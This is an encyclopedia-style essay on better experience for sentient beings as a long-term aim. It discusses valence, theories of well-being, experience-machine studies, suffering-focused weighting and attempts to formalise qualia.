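# Better Experience for Sentient Beings as a Goal for the Long-Term Future

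## What the aim is and where it comes from

Some philosophers and researchers judge the future by how life feels to the beings who live it. They want experience to improve over the long run for humans and for any other animal or mind that can feel. For example, a woman with complex regional pain syndrome may still feel her arm burning years after the injury has healed. Her doctors can record how far her elbow bends, how many hours she works and how many tablets she takes. Someone who holds this aim treats those figures mainly as evidence of how much pain she feels, because the pain is what they want to change. The Qualia Research Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies consciousness, lists her condition among several that still puzzle medicine, along with fibromyalgia, migraine and cluster headache.

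The aim includes more than ending pain. A person whose burning pain has stopped may still find most of her days flat, and there may be ways of feeling well that no one has ever experienced.

### Four terms

The aim concerns experience, meaning what it is like for a being to be in a particular state, rather than how the being behaves. Behaviour is usually a fair guide to experience, but a patient can smile through dinner despite a burning pain in her arm, and an actor can groan without being in pain.

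Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the hurt of a burn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is difficult to deny that qualia exist in this broad sense, but philosophers disagree about which mental states have them, whether they are intrinsic to whatever has them, and how they relate to the physical world. Early users of the term tied it to "sense-data", items in the mind that people supposedly perceive instead of external objects. The term had largely lost that association by the second half of the twentieth century, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, so people can now talk about qualia without holding any particular theory of perception.

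Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. A toothache has negative valence, the relief when it stops has positive valence, and the sight of a grey wall may have almost none. Valence can vary even when the sensation stays much the same. For example, one diner enjoys the burn of a chilli that another can't stand.

A sentient being can have experiences with valence, meaning experiences that feel good or bad, as a dog does when it has a thorn in its paw. A creature that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would have experiences but would not be sentient in this sense. It is uncertain which beings are sentient. Researchers at the Qualia Research Institute think it very probable that every animal with a nervous system is conscious and very unlikely that plants feel emotions, but there is no accepted test that could confirm these judgements.

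### Removing, raising and discovering

"Better experience" can mean removing bad experience, raising the level of the good experience people already know, or creating kinds of experience that no one has yet had. The Qualia Research Institute divides the benefits of understanding consciousness in nearly the same way, into less extreme suffering, a higher baseline of well-being and "new heights" of conscious states. The word "heights" is imprecise, because height is a matter of degree and a new kind of experience need not be more pleasant than the old ones. Someone who hears music for the first time has a new kind of experience, even if a hot bath would have felt nicer.

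A plan can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. A permanent general anaesthetic would end a patient's pain, but also everything else she might have felt. The extinction of all sentient life would do the same to every sentient being. In a milder case, a drug that flattens the emotions could leave a patient suffering less but also enjoying less. Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto for abolishing suffering through biotechnology, complains that older antidepressants frequently flatten the emotions when they ought to deepen them. This is an advocate's verdict on the drugs of the time, and Pearce partly exempts newer ones such as Prozac.

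Progress on one part of this aim can happen without progress on the others. A city that gives its residents better food, parks and company may improve the average day without helping the few who have cluster headaches. Research into unfamiliar states of mind might find dozens of new ones, including some that are frightening and some so strange that the people who experienced them couldn't say whether they would want to again.

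Two people can share the goal of better experience and spend their money on very different things. Those with a suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, will spend most of it on removing bad experience. Pearce wants to abolish suffering, raise everyday well-being far above its present level, and introduce "modes of experience" that humans now lack.

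### Three accounts of a good life

Why it should matter how a life feels depends on what makes a life go well for the one who lives it, which philosophers call well-being. They commonly sort theories of well-being into three kinds, following an appendix that Derek Parfit published in 1984.

Hedonism is the view that a life goes well or badly for the one who lives it only because of how pleasant or unpleasant its experiences are. A hedonist need not believe that people pursue only pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* uses "pleasure" broadly, to include contentment, gratitude, relief and tranquillity as well as ecstasy, and counts boredom and shame as displeasure. Hedonism is appealing because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. Robert Nozick raised the best-known objection in 1974. He imagined a machine that gives its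 users any experience they value, such as writing a great novel, without their ever suspecting that it isn't real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in. If he was right, something besides feeling affects how well a life goes. Hedonists can reply that the intuition is useful even if it is false, because people who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, and they enjoy friendship and work more when they believe these are valuable in themselves. The dispute is unresolved, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism after only a quick look at the machine case.

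On the objective-list view, goods such as knowledge or friendship also make a life better, regardless of how they feel. Pleasure is usually on the list too, so someone who holds this view can want better experience while denying that it is the only thing worth wanting. The view explains the unease about Nozick's machine, since a user who seems to be writing a novel has written nothing. Critics find the view elitist because it seems to imply that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Some defenders agree that it is elitist but say it can still be true. Others adopt a hybrid view, on which friendship benefits a hermit only if the hermit comes to enjoy or want it.

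The preference view is that a life goes well to the extent that the being gets what it wants. It owes much of its influence to economists, who could observe choices but could not measure pleasure directly. It also deals easily with the experience machine, because most would-be novelists want to write a novel, not merely to seem to. The view has trouble with strange desires. Parfit describes a free, unlimited drug that gives no pleasure, creates a strong desire for itself every morning and causes severe suffering if the user goes without. Anyone who starts taking it will satisfy one more strong desire each day, but it is hard to call that a gain. One possible fix is to count only the desires that a person would have with full information. John Rawls's example challenges this fix by imagining a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass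 on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, while others take the example as proof that the view is wrong.

The differences between the three accounts matter little for the patient with the burning arm. Her pain feels bad, she wants it gone, and it keeps her from her friends and from work she could be proud of. The accounts usually overlap in this way because people mostly want what they enjoy, and they enjoy the company of friends. A hospital or a charity can therefore usually act without choosing between them.

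The ability to design minds would weaken those ties. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe what each account would favour in a digital mind, which runs on a computer and may have experiences. A hedonist would build one whose pleasures are intense and do not fade with boredom or habit. A designer who held the preference view could give it wishes that are trivially easy to meet, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. A designer who held an objective-list view would build a mind with knowledge, virtue and friendships beyond the human range.

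These machines are very different, and one that does very well by its designer's standard may do badly by the others. The mind with the fourteen stars need not feel anything, because on one common understanding a preference is just part of what explains a system's behavior. If it feels nothing, building it would achieve nothing for someone whose aim is better experience. Many who hold the preference view would object that such a wish is too trivial to count, and would require that the being also endorse it or take joy in it. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could probably meet those conditions too. How much the accounts differ in practice therefore depends on how strict a version of the preference view one holds.

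### Why the long run matters

If civilisation lasts, most of its sentient beings have yet to exist, and a modest improvement in how an average life feels would reach an enormous number of them. Digital minds could make that number larger still. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can be copied quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, and that a digital mind would probably cost less to maintain than a human body. Computer chips also run at clock speeds millions of times higher than the firing rates of human neurons, so a digital mind might experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom assume, without trying to prove it, that a suitably built machine could be conscious. If that is false, such machines would add no experience, however many there were, and the argument from numbers would have to rest on humans, animals and their biological descendants.

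The other reason to look far ahead is that people may eventually choose what kinds of minds exist. Evolution shaped human pleasure and pain to serve reproduction, and it limited the pleasure. People enjoy food less when they are full, most rewards become less enjoyable with repetition, and not everyone can have the pleasure of outranking others. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may even have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, and no single meal affects those chances as much. Someone designing a new mind would not have to copy this imbalance, and could try to make pleasures as strong as the worst pains.

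That is speculation from evolutionary theory, and nobody has built such a mind. As Shulman and Bostrom mention, the same freedom would also allow misery beyond anything in human experience.

### From Bentham to Forethought

Hedonism is at least as old as Plato's dialogues, but the modern aim starts with Jeremy Bentham. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham called pain and pleasure the "two sovereign masters" of mankind and measured both by their duration and intensity. In 1863 John Stuart Mill added quality as a measure, arguing that some kinds of pleasure are worth more than others and that people who know both kinds can judge. Pearce extended the goal to all sentient life and proposed using biotechnology to make minds run on "gradients of bliss", meaning differences between degrees of well-being, instead of on pleasure and pain. He answers that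 the belief that emotional pain is indispensable may one day look quaint. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* compares that belief to one that appeared in *The New York Journal of Medicine* in 1847, that surgery could not do without pain.

In work from 2003 to 2008, Nick Bostrom turned to modes of being, his term for the ways of living, thinking and feeling that a kind of mind makes possible. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, argues that some modes beyond the present human range would be very worthwhile. The Qualia Research Institute, which Michael Johnson, Andrés Gómez Emilsson and Romeo Stevens incorporated in December 2018, added a programme of measurement, and Zuckerman (2021), in *History & 2021 Strategy*, describes an accurate "valence meter" as one of its guiding goals. Pearce and Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Pearce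 sits on the institute's advisory board, according to his EA Forum profile, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Most recently, MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, asks whether improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves as much effort as survival. MacAskill leaves open what the best futures would contain, so experience is only one candidate.

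### The steps

Anyone who takes up the aim has several things to do, roughly in this order, and a mistake at one step carries over into the steps after it:

1. Decide what makes one experience better than another.
2. State the goal so that it refers to something definite. "Happiness" and "suffering" may be too vague to aim at.
3. Measure experience, and find a way to compare one mind's experience with another's.
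4. Choose means of raising the everyday level of experience.
5. Work out whether and how to reach kinds of experience that no one has had.
6. Decide how to use limited matter, energy and money to produce as much good experience as possible.
7. Weigh the aim against other goals for the long run, survival among them.

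## Deciding what makes one experience better than another

Valence is the obvious standard for comparing experiences. But people also prize experiences for being refined, varied, new or true to the facts, and some hold that nothing beats being untroubled. These standards usually agree. To see where they part, suppose that four people live equally long lives:

- One woman feels the same intense bliss at every waking hour and never tires of it.
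- One man has many moderate pleasures, such as cooking, music, friendship and work he likes, along with a few dull or painful hours each day.
- Another woman is calm. She craves nothing, and nothing troubles her.
- Another man has a life as full as the first man's and enjoys it much more, but his happiness rests on falsehoods. His family and colleagues only pretend to love and respect him, like those of a businessman whom the philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined.

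### Whether pleasures have anything in common

Valence can rank these lives only if good experiences are all good in the same respect, and many philosophers doubt that they are. Derek Parfit compared satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and found no distinctive quality common to them all. Fred Feldman contrasted the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cold, bracing pleasure of drinking a beer. Unpleasant experiences are just as varied, since guilt feels nothing like a toothache or the smell of sour milk. If pleasures have no common quality, it is unclear what it means to call drinking a beer more pleasant than reading a tragedy.

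One reply is that pleasures are alike because people want them to continue, not because they share a feeling. Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, objects that this gets the explanation backwards. People want pancakes because pancakes taste good. If "tastes good" only meant "I want it", the good taste couldn't explain why people want them.

Jeremy Bentham thought that a separate feeling of pleasure or pain accompanies each sensation, as if everyone carried an inner gauge that rises and falls. Moen answers that a person who jams a finger feels the finger hurt, rather than a neutral sensation in the finger and a separate drop on the gauge. Someone who eats chocolate while pinching a finger can also feel mild pleasure and mild pain at once, which is hard to explain with a single gauge.

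Moen thinks pleasure and pain are opposite ends of one dimension along which experiences vary. Following Kagan, Moen compares this dimension to loudness. A symphony, falling rain and birdsong sound very different, but each has a volume, and nobody hears the volume apart from the sound. Similarly, drinking a beer and sunbathing could be equally pleasant while differing in every other respect. The view also explains how adults can enjoy the coffee they hated as children. The taste may be much the same, but it has moved along the dimension from unpleasant to pleasant. Moen doesn't claim that every sensation could fall anywhere on the dimension, and doubts that a burn could ever feel pleasant.

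This shows that very different pleasures could share a common measure, but not that they do. Parfit could reply that he can hear how loud the rain is but finds no comparable feature in his experience of reading a tragedy. To argue that pleasures do share a measure, Moen relies mostly on the failure of rival theories and on a speculative argument that consciousness could have evolved only if it drew animals towards some things and away from others.

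There is some outside evidence for Moen's view. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette cites experiments by Michel Cabanac and others in which subjects rated bodily and mental pleasures and displeasures on one scale and then tended to choose whatever gave the highest total. However, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, Shriver argues that pleasure and pain are different types of experience because they depend on different parts of the brain. Moen could still be right, since people sense warmth and cold through different nerve fibres yet rank both on one scale of temperature.

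### Whether feeling good is a way of being good

Even if there is such a dimension, someone could ask why moving up it counts as an improvement. Rawlette answers that goodness is part of how pleasure feels. She imagines a scientist who lists every quality found in human experience. After recording the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist is left with two qualities that only the words "good" and "bad" fit. Rawlette argues that describing these two qualities accurately already involves evaluating them.

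G. E. Moore objected to definitions of this kind because "Is pleasure good?" seems a real question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" doesn't. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses, and that the first question seems open only because people hear the word in its wider sense, meaning good all things considered. On her account, a torturer's pleasure is terrible in that sense, because a taste for cruelty does enormous harm, but purely as a feeling it is as good as the equal pleasure of someone nursing an injured bird.

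Christine Korsgaard and Sharon Street hold instead that pain is bad because of the attitude people take to it. Korsgaard points out that lying down helps, although the sensations stay the same. Rawlette answers that pain normally combines a sensation, such as burning or stabbing, with a feeling of badness. She says morphine and certain brain lesions can remove the feeling of badness and leave the sensation, which Moen compares to turning down the volume. She denies that this feeling is just an urge to avoid the sensation, since people sometimes pull away by reflex without feeling any pain.

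She also describes how Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors to warn leprosy patients who could no longer feel pain in their hands and feet. The patients ignored the warnings. When Brand's team tried a system that caused real pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, the patients switched it off.

Brand's experience is good evidence that pain moves people in a way that bare information doesn't. It is weaker evidence that pain is bad independently of anyone's attitude, a claim Street and Korsgaard dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against sliding from "quality" meaning felt character to "quality" meaning worth. It adds that arguments from how pleasure feels could at most show that pleasure is good, not that nothing else is. Someone can still aim for better experience without believing that nothing else is good.

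### Mill's judges

John Stuart Mill wanted to answer the charge that Bentham's hedonism was a "doctrine worthy only of swine". He proposed asking people who had experienced two pleasures which they preferred. If most of them chose one, he considered it the more desirable pleasure. This test can be used without an instrument for measuring pleasure.

The usual criticism is that Mill's test faces a dilemma. Suppose the judges prefer reading a tragedy to taking a hot bath. If they find the tragedy more pleasant, valence explains their choice. If they find the bath more pleasant but still choose the tragedy, they must value something besides pleasure, and Mill has given up hedonism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best way out is to say that there are several basic kinds of pleasure and that some differences between them add value of their own. But if pleasantness works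 like volume, as Moen thinks, then something other than pleasantness makes the tragedy better than the bath. A person could accept this and still care only about experience, but she would have to say which felt qualities matter besides valence, and Mill's test doesn't identify them.

The judges may also be biased. Someone who has spent thirty years on opera has reasons to rate it highly that have little to do with how it feels. The judges' preferences also give only a ranking, which doesn't show how much better watching a tragedy is than taking a bath.

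Perhaps no one is qualified to judge the life of the woman in constant bliss. The philosopher K. Inglis asked people at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being plugged into a machine that gives a constant heroin-like high but no experience of a world. Only 5.3% called this a good future to aim for, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. But by Mill's test, people who have never felt such a state are not qualified to reject it. They may also have imagined being bored, which pure pleasure would exclude.

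### Variety, novelty and richness

Constant bliss may put people off partly because it never changes. In ordinary life, people have good reason to want change because pleasures fade when repeated or prolonged. Mathison (2018) notes in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, a thesis on what makes lives go badly, that another gin and tonic eventually adds no happiness and then adds suffering, and that a massage can go on too long. Anyone who cares only about valence will therefore seek variety as a means to experiences that feel better.

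Variety prevents boredom, so testing whether it also has value in itself requires a case where nobody gets bored. Suppose two people enjoy every hour of their lives equally, but one listens to the same song all her life while the other moves between songs, meals, friends and work. If valence is all that matters, their lives are equally good. Many people would still choose the second life, perhaps because it contains more of what a mind can feel. It is hard to know how much of that preference comes from imagining that the first life would become boring.

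A first migraine is a new kind of experience, but few people would call it an improvement, so variety can't be good wherever it occurs. It more plausibly adds value only to experiences that already feel good. We would still have to decide what counts as a new kind of experience. A man who drinks a different bottle of wine each evening has great variety if every wine is its own kind, but almost none if all wine is a single kind.

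Novelty is different from variety. A woman with amnesia could hear her favourite song as if for the first time every morning, and her life would be full of novelty without any variety. But the thrill of a first hearing already counts towards the experience's valence, so adding a bonus for novelty might count it twice. Richness is how much an experience contains at one moment. Hearing a full orchestra, for example, is richer than hearing a single flute. Since that difference is part of what the experience is like, richness is a good candidate for the extra felt quality that Mill needed. But being in a crowded, noisy station is also a rich experience, so richness seems to matter only when the experience is already good.

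### Whether anything is better than calm

The Epicureans held that the greatest possible pleasure is the complete absence of pain. If they were right, nothing could improve the calm woman's life. When someone is thirsty, much of the pleasure of a beer comes from ending the thirst. A person who craves nothing has no thirst to end, and an extra pleasure would only give her something she didn't miss. Some suffering-focused views reach the same conclusion and treat relief as the only good.

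But many pleasures don't relieve anything. Someone who walks past a garden and smells roses wasn't in distress beforehand. Shriver also uses evidence from the brain to argue against the idea that pleasure is just the absence of pain. Scans show sixteen regions that are active in both, but pleasure and pain depend on different regions. Damage to the ventral pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, can leave people unable to feel pleasure. Damage to parts of the anterior cingulate cortex or the insula can leave them feeling pain that no longer bothers them. If pleasure were just the absence of pain, a patient with a damaged ventral pallidum who had no aches or worries would be feeling the greatest pleasure possible.

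An Epicurean could accept all this about feelings and still hold that pleasure above the level of calm has no value. This implies that a day of joy is worth no more than a day of dreamless sleep. She might answer that calm is a pleasant feeling, which a sleeper lacks. But if calm is good because it is pleasant, a more pleasant state should be better.

Another of Shriver's arguments partly supports the Epicurean. Nobody can suffer without some wish for the suffering to stop, but it is possible to want something without enjoying it, or to enjoy it without wanting it. In some experiments, people worked for small doses of drugs while reporting no pleasure from them. Rats with damage to their motivational system still made the facial expressions of pleasure when given sugar, but no longer tried to get it. So someone who is suffering always wants a change, while someone who only lacks pleasure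 may not. Shriver concludes that pleasure and pain matter in different ways, which is a much weaker claim than that pleasure doesn't matter. If Rawlette is right that pleasure feels good whether or not anyone wants it, the absence of a desire for pleasure doesn't affect its value.

### How much pain counts against pleasure

A more moderate suffering-focused view accepts that pleasure is good but holds that pain outweighs equally intense pleasure. Mathison distinguishes this view from two claims that are easily confused with it. One is that the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures, which could be true even if pain and pleasure of equal intensity always cancelled out. The other is that people have a stronger duty to relieve suffering than to cause happiness, which is a claim about what they owe to others.

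The confusion weakens some well-known arguments. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld imagines a drug that gives a person pleasure as intense as the pain that anaesthesia prevents. Few people would think the drug as important as anaesthesia, and Mayerfeld infers that pain matters more than equally intense pleasure. Mathison agrees with the conclusion but sees another possible explanation for people's judgment. The pain of surgery without anaesthesia may be so intense that no one can imagine a pleasure to match it, even when asked to.

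To avoid this problem, Mathison compares pains only with pains and pleasures only with pleasures. Mayerfeld judges that twelve hours of extreme torture would be worse than a lifetime of loneliness and mild misery. If so, doubling a pain's intensity more than doubles how bad it is. The same doesn't seem to be true of pleasure, since Mathison would not trade a lifetime of back rubs, films and good meals for twelve hours of euphoria. The argument is fairly persuasive for extreme pain, but it is much less helpful for judging whether a mild headache outweighs a mildly pleasant walk.

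Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view, that equal amounts of pleasure and pain cancel out. His defenders can ask what "equally intense" means. If it means that a person would accept the pain to get the pleasure, then the two cancel by definition. Mathison needs a measure of intensity that doesn't depend on value, and suggests attention, since stronger feelings leave less of it for anything else. This is only a rough guide, because an itch can take up a good deal of attention without being very bad.

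Psychologists have evidence that bad events affect people more than good ones. Shriver describes a study in which people recorded their feelings for 56 days. On days with similar numbers of good and bad events, they reported significantly more negative feeling than positive. Larsen and Prizmic estimated that about 3.14 units of positive feeling balance one unit of negative feeling. Some of the work behind that estimate also proposed a precise tipping point for flourishing, and critics have since discredited the mathematics.

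Even reliable figures of this kind would not show that pain should get triple weight. Suppose an insult causes three unhappy hours and a compliment causes one happy hour. The insult already counts for three times as much when we add up the hours, so tripling the unhappy hours would count the same effect twice. The case for extra weight therefore rests mainly on judgements about extreme suffering.

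### Experience in touch with reality

The standards so far don't distinguish the deceived man from someone equally happy whose life is what it seems. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined users floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. In a 1989 version, friendly aliens provide the machine, users enter it for life and forget having done so, and everyone else may plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. Most people refuse to plug in. If the best explanation is that they value contact with reality for its own sake, and the best explanation for their valuing it is that it really is valuable, then how a life feels is not all that matters.

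Experimenters have questioned whether that is the best explanation. In one of Dan Weijers's tests, reported in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), about a third of those who refused to enter did so partly for reasons the story rules out, such as the worry that the machine would break down. Philosophers are little better than other people at accepting the story's conditions, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People's answers also depend on how the pleasure is produced. Hindriks and Douven found that 29% would accept a machine but 53% would accept a pill, which would leave them perceiving the real world.

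De Brigard (2010) reversed the choice in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* He asked students to imagine learning that they had lived their whole lives inside a machine, and to say whether they wanted to leave. In the scenario given to some students, their real life was in a maximum security prison. In the one given to others, they were really a millionaire artist in Monaco.

Weijers then tried to remove people's bias toward their present state, whether that state is life in a machine or in reality. His participants chose between the two for a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in each and has had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also used Boris but made both lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, offered people a private machine with better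 health and far more enjoyment, and told one group that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own.

| Study | Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | Nozick's original machine | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, or leave for prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, or leave for wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | 82 | 54.5% |
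| Rowland | Boris, with equal pleasure in both lives | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Private machine | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Private machine, family and friends already in theirs | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard explains his results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. His groups were small, and the prison result alone is weak evidence, since anyone who dislikes prison would stay in the machine. The Monaco result is stronger evidence, because half the students turned down a real life in which they were rich. Even so, the reversed story still leaves room for the bias, which now favours the machine because it is the familiar option.

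In Weijers's test with Boris, the share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's story and the final version. Of these, 16 came from removing distractions in the story, 12 from choosing for a stranger and 12 from dividing Boris's past equally. Attachment to the present state is therefore real, but as a rough estimate, it may account for less than half of the change.

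Preferring one's current life may not always be a bias, either. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) takes up Basil Smith's argument that people who want to keep their friends and home are holding on to things of value. The 2018 results fit this argument well. The share of people who would stay outside fell from 58% to 32% once their family and friends had gone into machines. Many people who seem to value reality may mostly value being with the people they know. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that some people may refuse because they dislike risk.

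Still, nearly half of Weijers's participants chose the real life for Boris although it would be less enjoyable. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality. The survey didn't offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, but only one of the 73 said anything like that when explaining their choice. However, Boris loses no happiness by living in reality in this version, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it. The result therefore doesn't show how much happiness people would give up for reality. Together, the studies suggest that many people place some value on contact with reality but will trade it for enough pleasure.

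It is also unclear how far such a trade could go in the other direction. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, imagines a life full of knowledge, friendship and other such goods, but with no pleasure and a great deal of pain. Plausibly, beyond some amount of pain, no quantity of these goods could raise the life's value above a certain level. But such a threshold would have an odd result, because two lives that differ by a tiny amount of pain could receive the same enormous gains in knowledge and friendship and end up vastly different in value.

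If a real life and a simulated one feel exactly alike, they contain the same experience. Someone who aims for better experience but prefers the real life also wants something else, and should list it as a separate goal.

### Ranking the four lives

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice of standard. Each person is awake for sixteen hours a day, and each hour has a score on a cardinal scale, which measures how large the differences between hours are instead of only ranking the hours. The blissful woman scores +8 every hour. The man with the varied life has twelve hours at +4 and four at −3. The calm woman scores 0 every hour. The deceived man has fourteen hours at +7 and two at −2.

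| Standard | Best to worst, with daily score |
|---|---|
| Valence alone | Bliss 128, deceived 94, varied 36, calm 0 |
| Variety triples the value of pleasures | Deceived 290, varied 132, bliss 128, calm 0 |
| Only the absence of trouble counts | Bliss and calm 0, deceived −4, varied −12 |
| Pain counts five times as much as pleasure | Bliss 128, deceived 78, calm 0, varied −12 |
| Pleasures founded on false beliefs count for nothing | Bliss 128, varied 36, calm 0, deceived −4 |

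Mill's test gives no scores, but its judges would probably rank the deceived man first if they considered only how each life feels. He believes he has love, friendship and achievement, and he enjoys them more than the man who really has them. The judges would have to know about the deception to reverse that order.

If tranquillity scores zero, the calm life overtakes the varied life only when pain counts more than four times as much as pleasure. At Larsen and Prizmic's ratio of about three, the varied life is still slightly ahead. But if tranquillity is mildly pleasant, say +2 an hour, the calm life scores 32 and moves ahead once pain counts more than about 1.3 times as much as pleasure. So the comparison depends less on the moral weight of pain than on whether calm feels like anything.

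The deceived man ranks below the man with the varied life once false beliefs remove about 60% of the value of his pleasures. Feldman has proposed a form of hedonism with this kind of adjustment, in which pleasure taken in something true counts for more. The calculation doesn't discount the deceived man's pains, because a headache is just as bad when the person who has it is deceived about his life. The blissful woman's score stays the same because her bliss isn't about anything and so can't be mistaken. Someone who wants people to engage with the world, and not only to avoid error, would lower her score too.

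Some changes are improvements by every standard. If someone turned the varied man's four bad hours into neutral ones without deceiving him, his score would rise in every row of the table.

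## Stating the goal so that it refers to something definite

The ranking of the four lives relied on invented scores for each hour. Nobody can measure such scores in a person, and they may not correspond to anything in people. A doctor who wants to bring down a fever can rely on the patient having a definite temperature. Someone who wants to make experience better similarly needs there to be a definite fact about how good an experience is.

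The goal refers to something definite only if there is a fact about which systems have experiences. If there is no fact about whether a crab feels anything in boiling water, a law requiring cooks to stun crabs first would neither improve experience nor fail to improve it. Some experiences must also really be better than others, though not every pair has to be ranked. A burn could be worse than an itch even if there is no fact about whether grief is worse than nausea.

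Adding up experiences also requires units, because the sum depends on how much better one experience is than another. If the number of beings can change, the scale needs a zero as well, to determine whether an extra life adds to the total or subtracts from it.

### What an order allows without units

Suppose a clinic must choose between two plans for two patients, and it scores each patient's experience, with higher numbers for better experience. Plan A would leave one patient at 0 and the other at 9, for a total of 9. Plan B would leave both at 4, for a total of 8. But on an ordinal scale the numbers only rank the states, so the clinic could just as well write 0, 2 and 3 in place of 0, 4 and 9. Plan A would then total 3 and plan B would total 4. Without units, there is no fact about which plan produces more good experience.

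The clinic can still aim at something definite. It can look for a third plan that is better than plan B for one patient and no worse for the other. If the order ranks both patients' experiences together, the clinic can put the worse-off patient first, which means choosing plan B under either set of numbers. It can also pick a reference state, such as a bad toothache, and try to reduce the hours people spend in anything worse, which can be counted even if pain has no units.

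These aims would suit many people with a suffering-focused view. But counting hours treats everything below the line alike, so sparing a thousand people an hour of pain slightly worse than a toothache would count for more than sparing nine hundred people an hour of torture. These aims also don't show how much bliss would make up for a given pain, or whether many modest improvements are worth more than a few large ones, because answering those questions requires units.

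### Johnson's three assumptions

*Principia Qualia* (Johnson, 2016) sets out what would have to be true for valence to have an exact theory. Qualia formalism is the claim that for every experience there is a mathematical object with exactly the same structure. Shades of grey, for example, can be represented as points on a line, where each shade has its own point and similar shades are close together. Qualia structuralism adds that the object has a rich structure, so it makes sense to ask about its shape. Johnson thinks it forms one connected whole and probably has a geometry, partly because visual space is geometric and colours combine as vectors do. Valence realism is the claim that each experience has a definite valence, which someone could in principle measure.

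Johnson defends each assumption partly by describing what would follow if it were false:

| Assumption | If it is false, according to Johnson | Johnson's reason for accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualia formalism | Nobody can quantify consciousness, and there is no formal knowledge of it to discover | The history of science suggests that phenomena are not unquantifiable by nature |
| Qualia structuralism | Most knowledge about qualia, such as which ones feel better, is probably out of reach forever | Experience has regularities, and people predict their own future experiences fairly well |
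| Valence realism | Nobody can say much about ethics or valence with confidence | People act as if some experiences are objectively better, down to very fine differences |

Some of these consequences seem too drastic. Gómez-Emilsson (2020), in *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, compares consciousness to electromagnetism, where four equations connect lightning, electricity and magnets. He contrasts both with life, where biologists found complicated chemistry but no formula for "life itself". Yet biologists have learned a lot about life without such a formula. If consciousness resembles life in this respect, doctors could still find out what makes a burning arm hurt less.

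The argument for valence realism also proves less than Johnson needs. People's choices, like the preferences of Mill's judges, reveal only a ranking. And a person might have no definite overall valence at a given moment. Gómez-Emilsson describes someone who is enjoying a concert but needs the toilet and has just broken up with her boyfriend. He thinks the mixture can still be summed up by whether she is having a good time. But her answer may depend on what she was attending to when asked, in which case only the parts of her experience would have a definite valence.

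### When a structure belongs to experience

Another problem for qualia formalism is that mathematical descriptions of experience are too easy to produce. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, find that the standard in recent work is that a structure describes experience if its elements stand for features of experience and it satisfies its own axioms. Suppose we assign distances to colours, with red 1 unit from orange and 3 units from blue. Multiplying every distance by seven gives a different structure that also meets this standard. The same set of colours can even have two incompatible structures, one in which every colour stands apart from all the others and one in which the colours form two clumps.

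Kleiner and Ludwig propose a stricter test, under which a structure belongs to experience only if it has a matching felt feature that changes exactly when a change of experience breaks the structure. For example, an orange patch looks more like a red patch than a blue one does. If someone swaps the orange patch for a violet one, this order of similarity may break, and the felt resemblance changes with it.

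The same test can help separate order from units. An order of valence passes if any change in the order changes which experiences feel worse than others. Units require more. A patient might notice that going from an ache to a stabbing pain was a bigger jump than going from no pain to the ache. If people can reliably compare such jumps, their experience contains more than an order. The size of the unit would still be a convention, as it is for degrees Celsius, because multiplying the numbers assigned to every gap by seven changes nothing that the patient feels.

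### If there are no qualia

Some philosophers deny that experience has private, intrinsic qualities. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) names Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish among them. Frankish defends illusionism, the view that the brain falsely represents its own states as having such qualities. Illusionists accept that a woman with a burning pain in her arm is really in a state that seizes her attention, ruins her sleep and makes her beg for relief. They deny only that she also has an extra inner quality that explains none of these effects.

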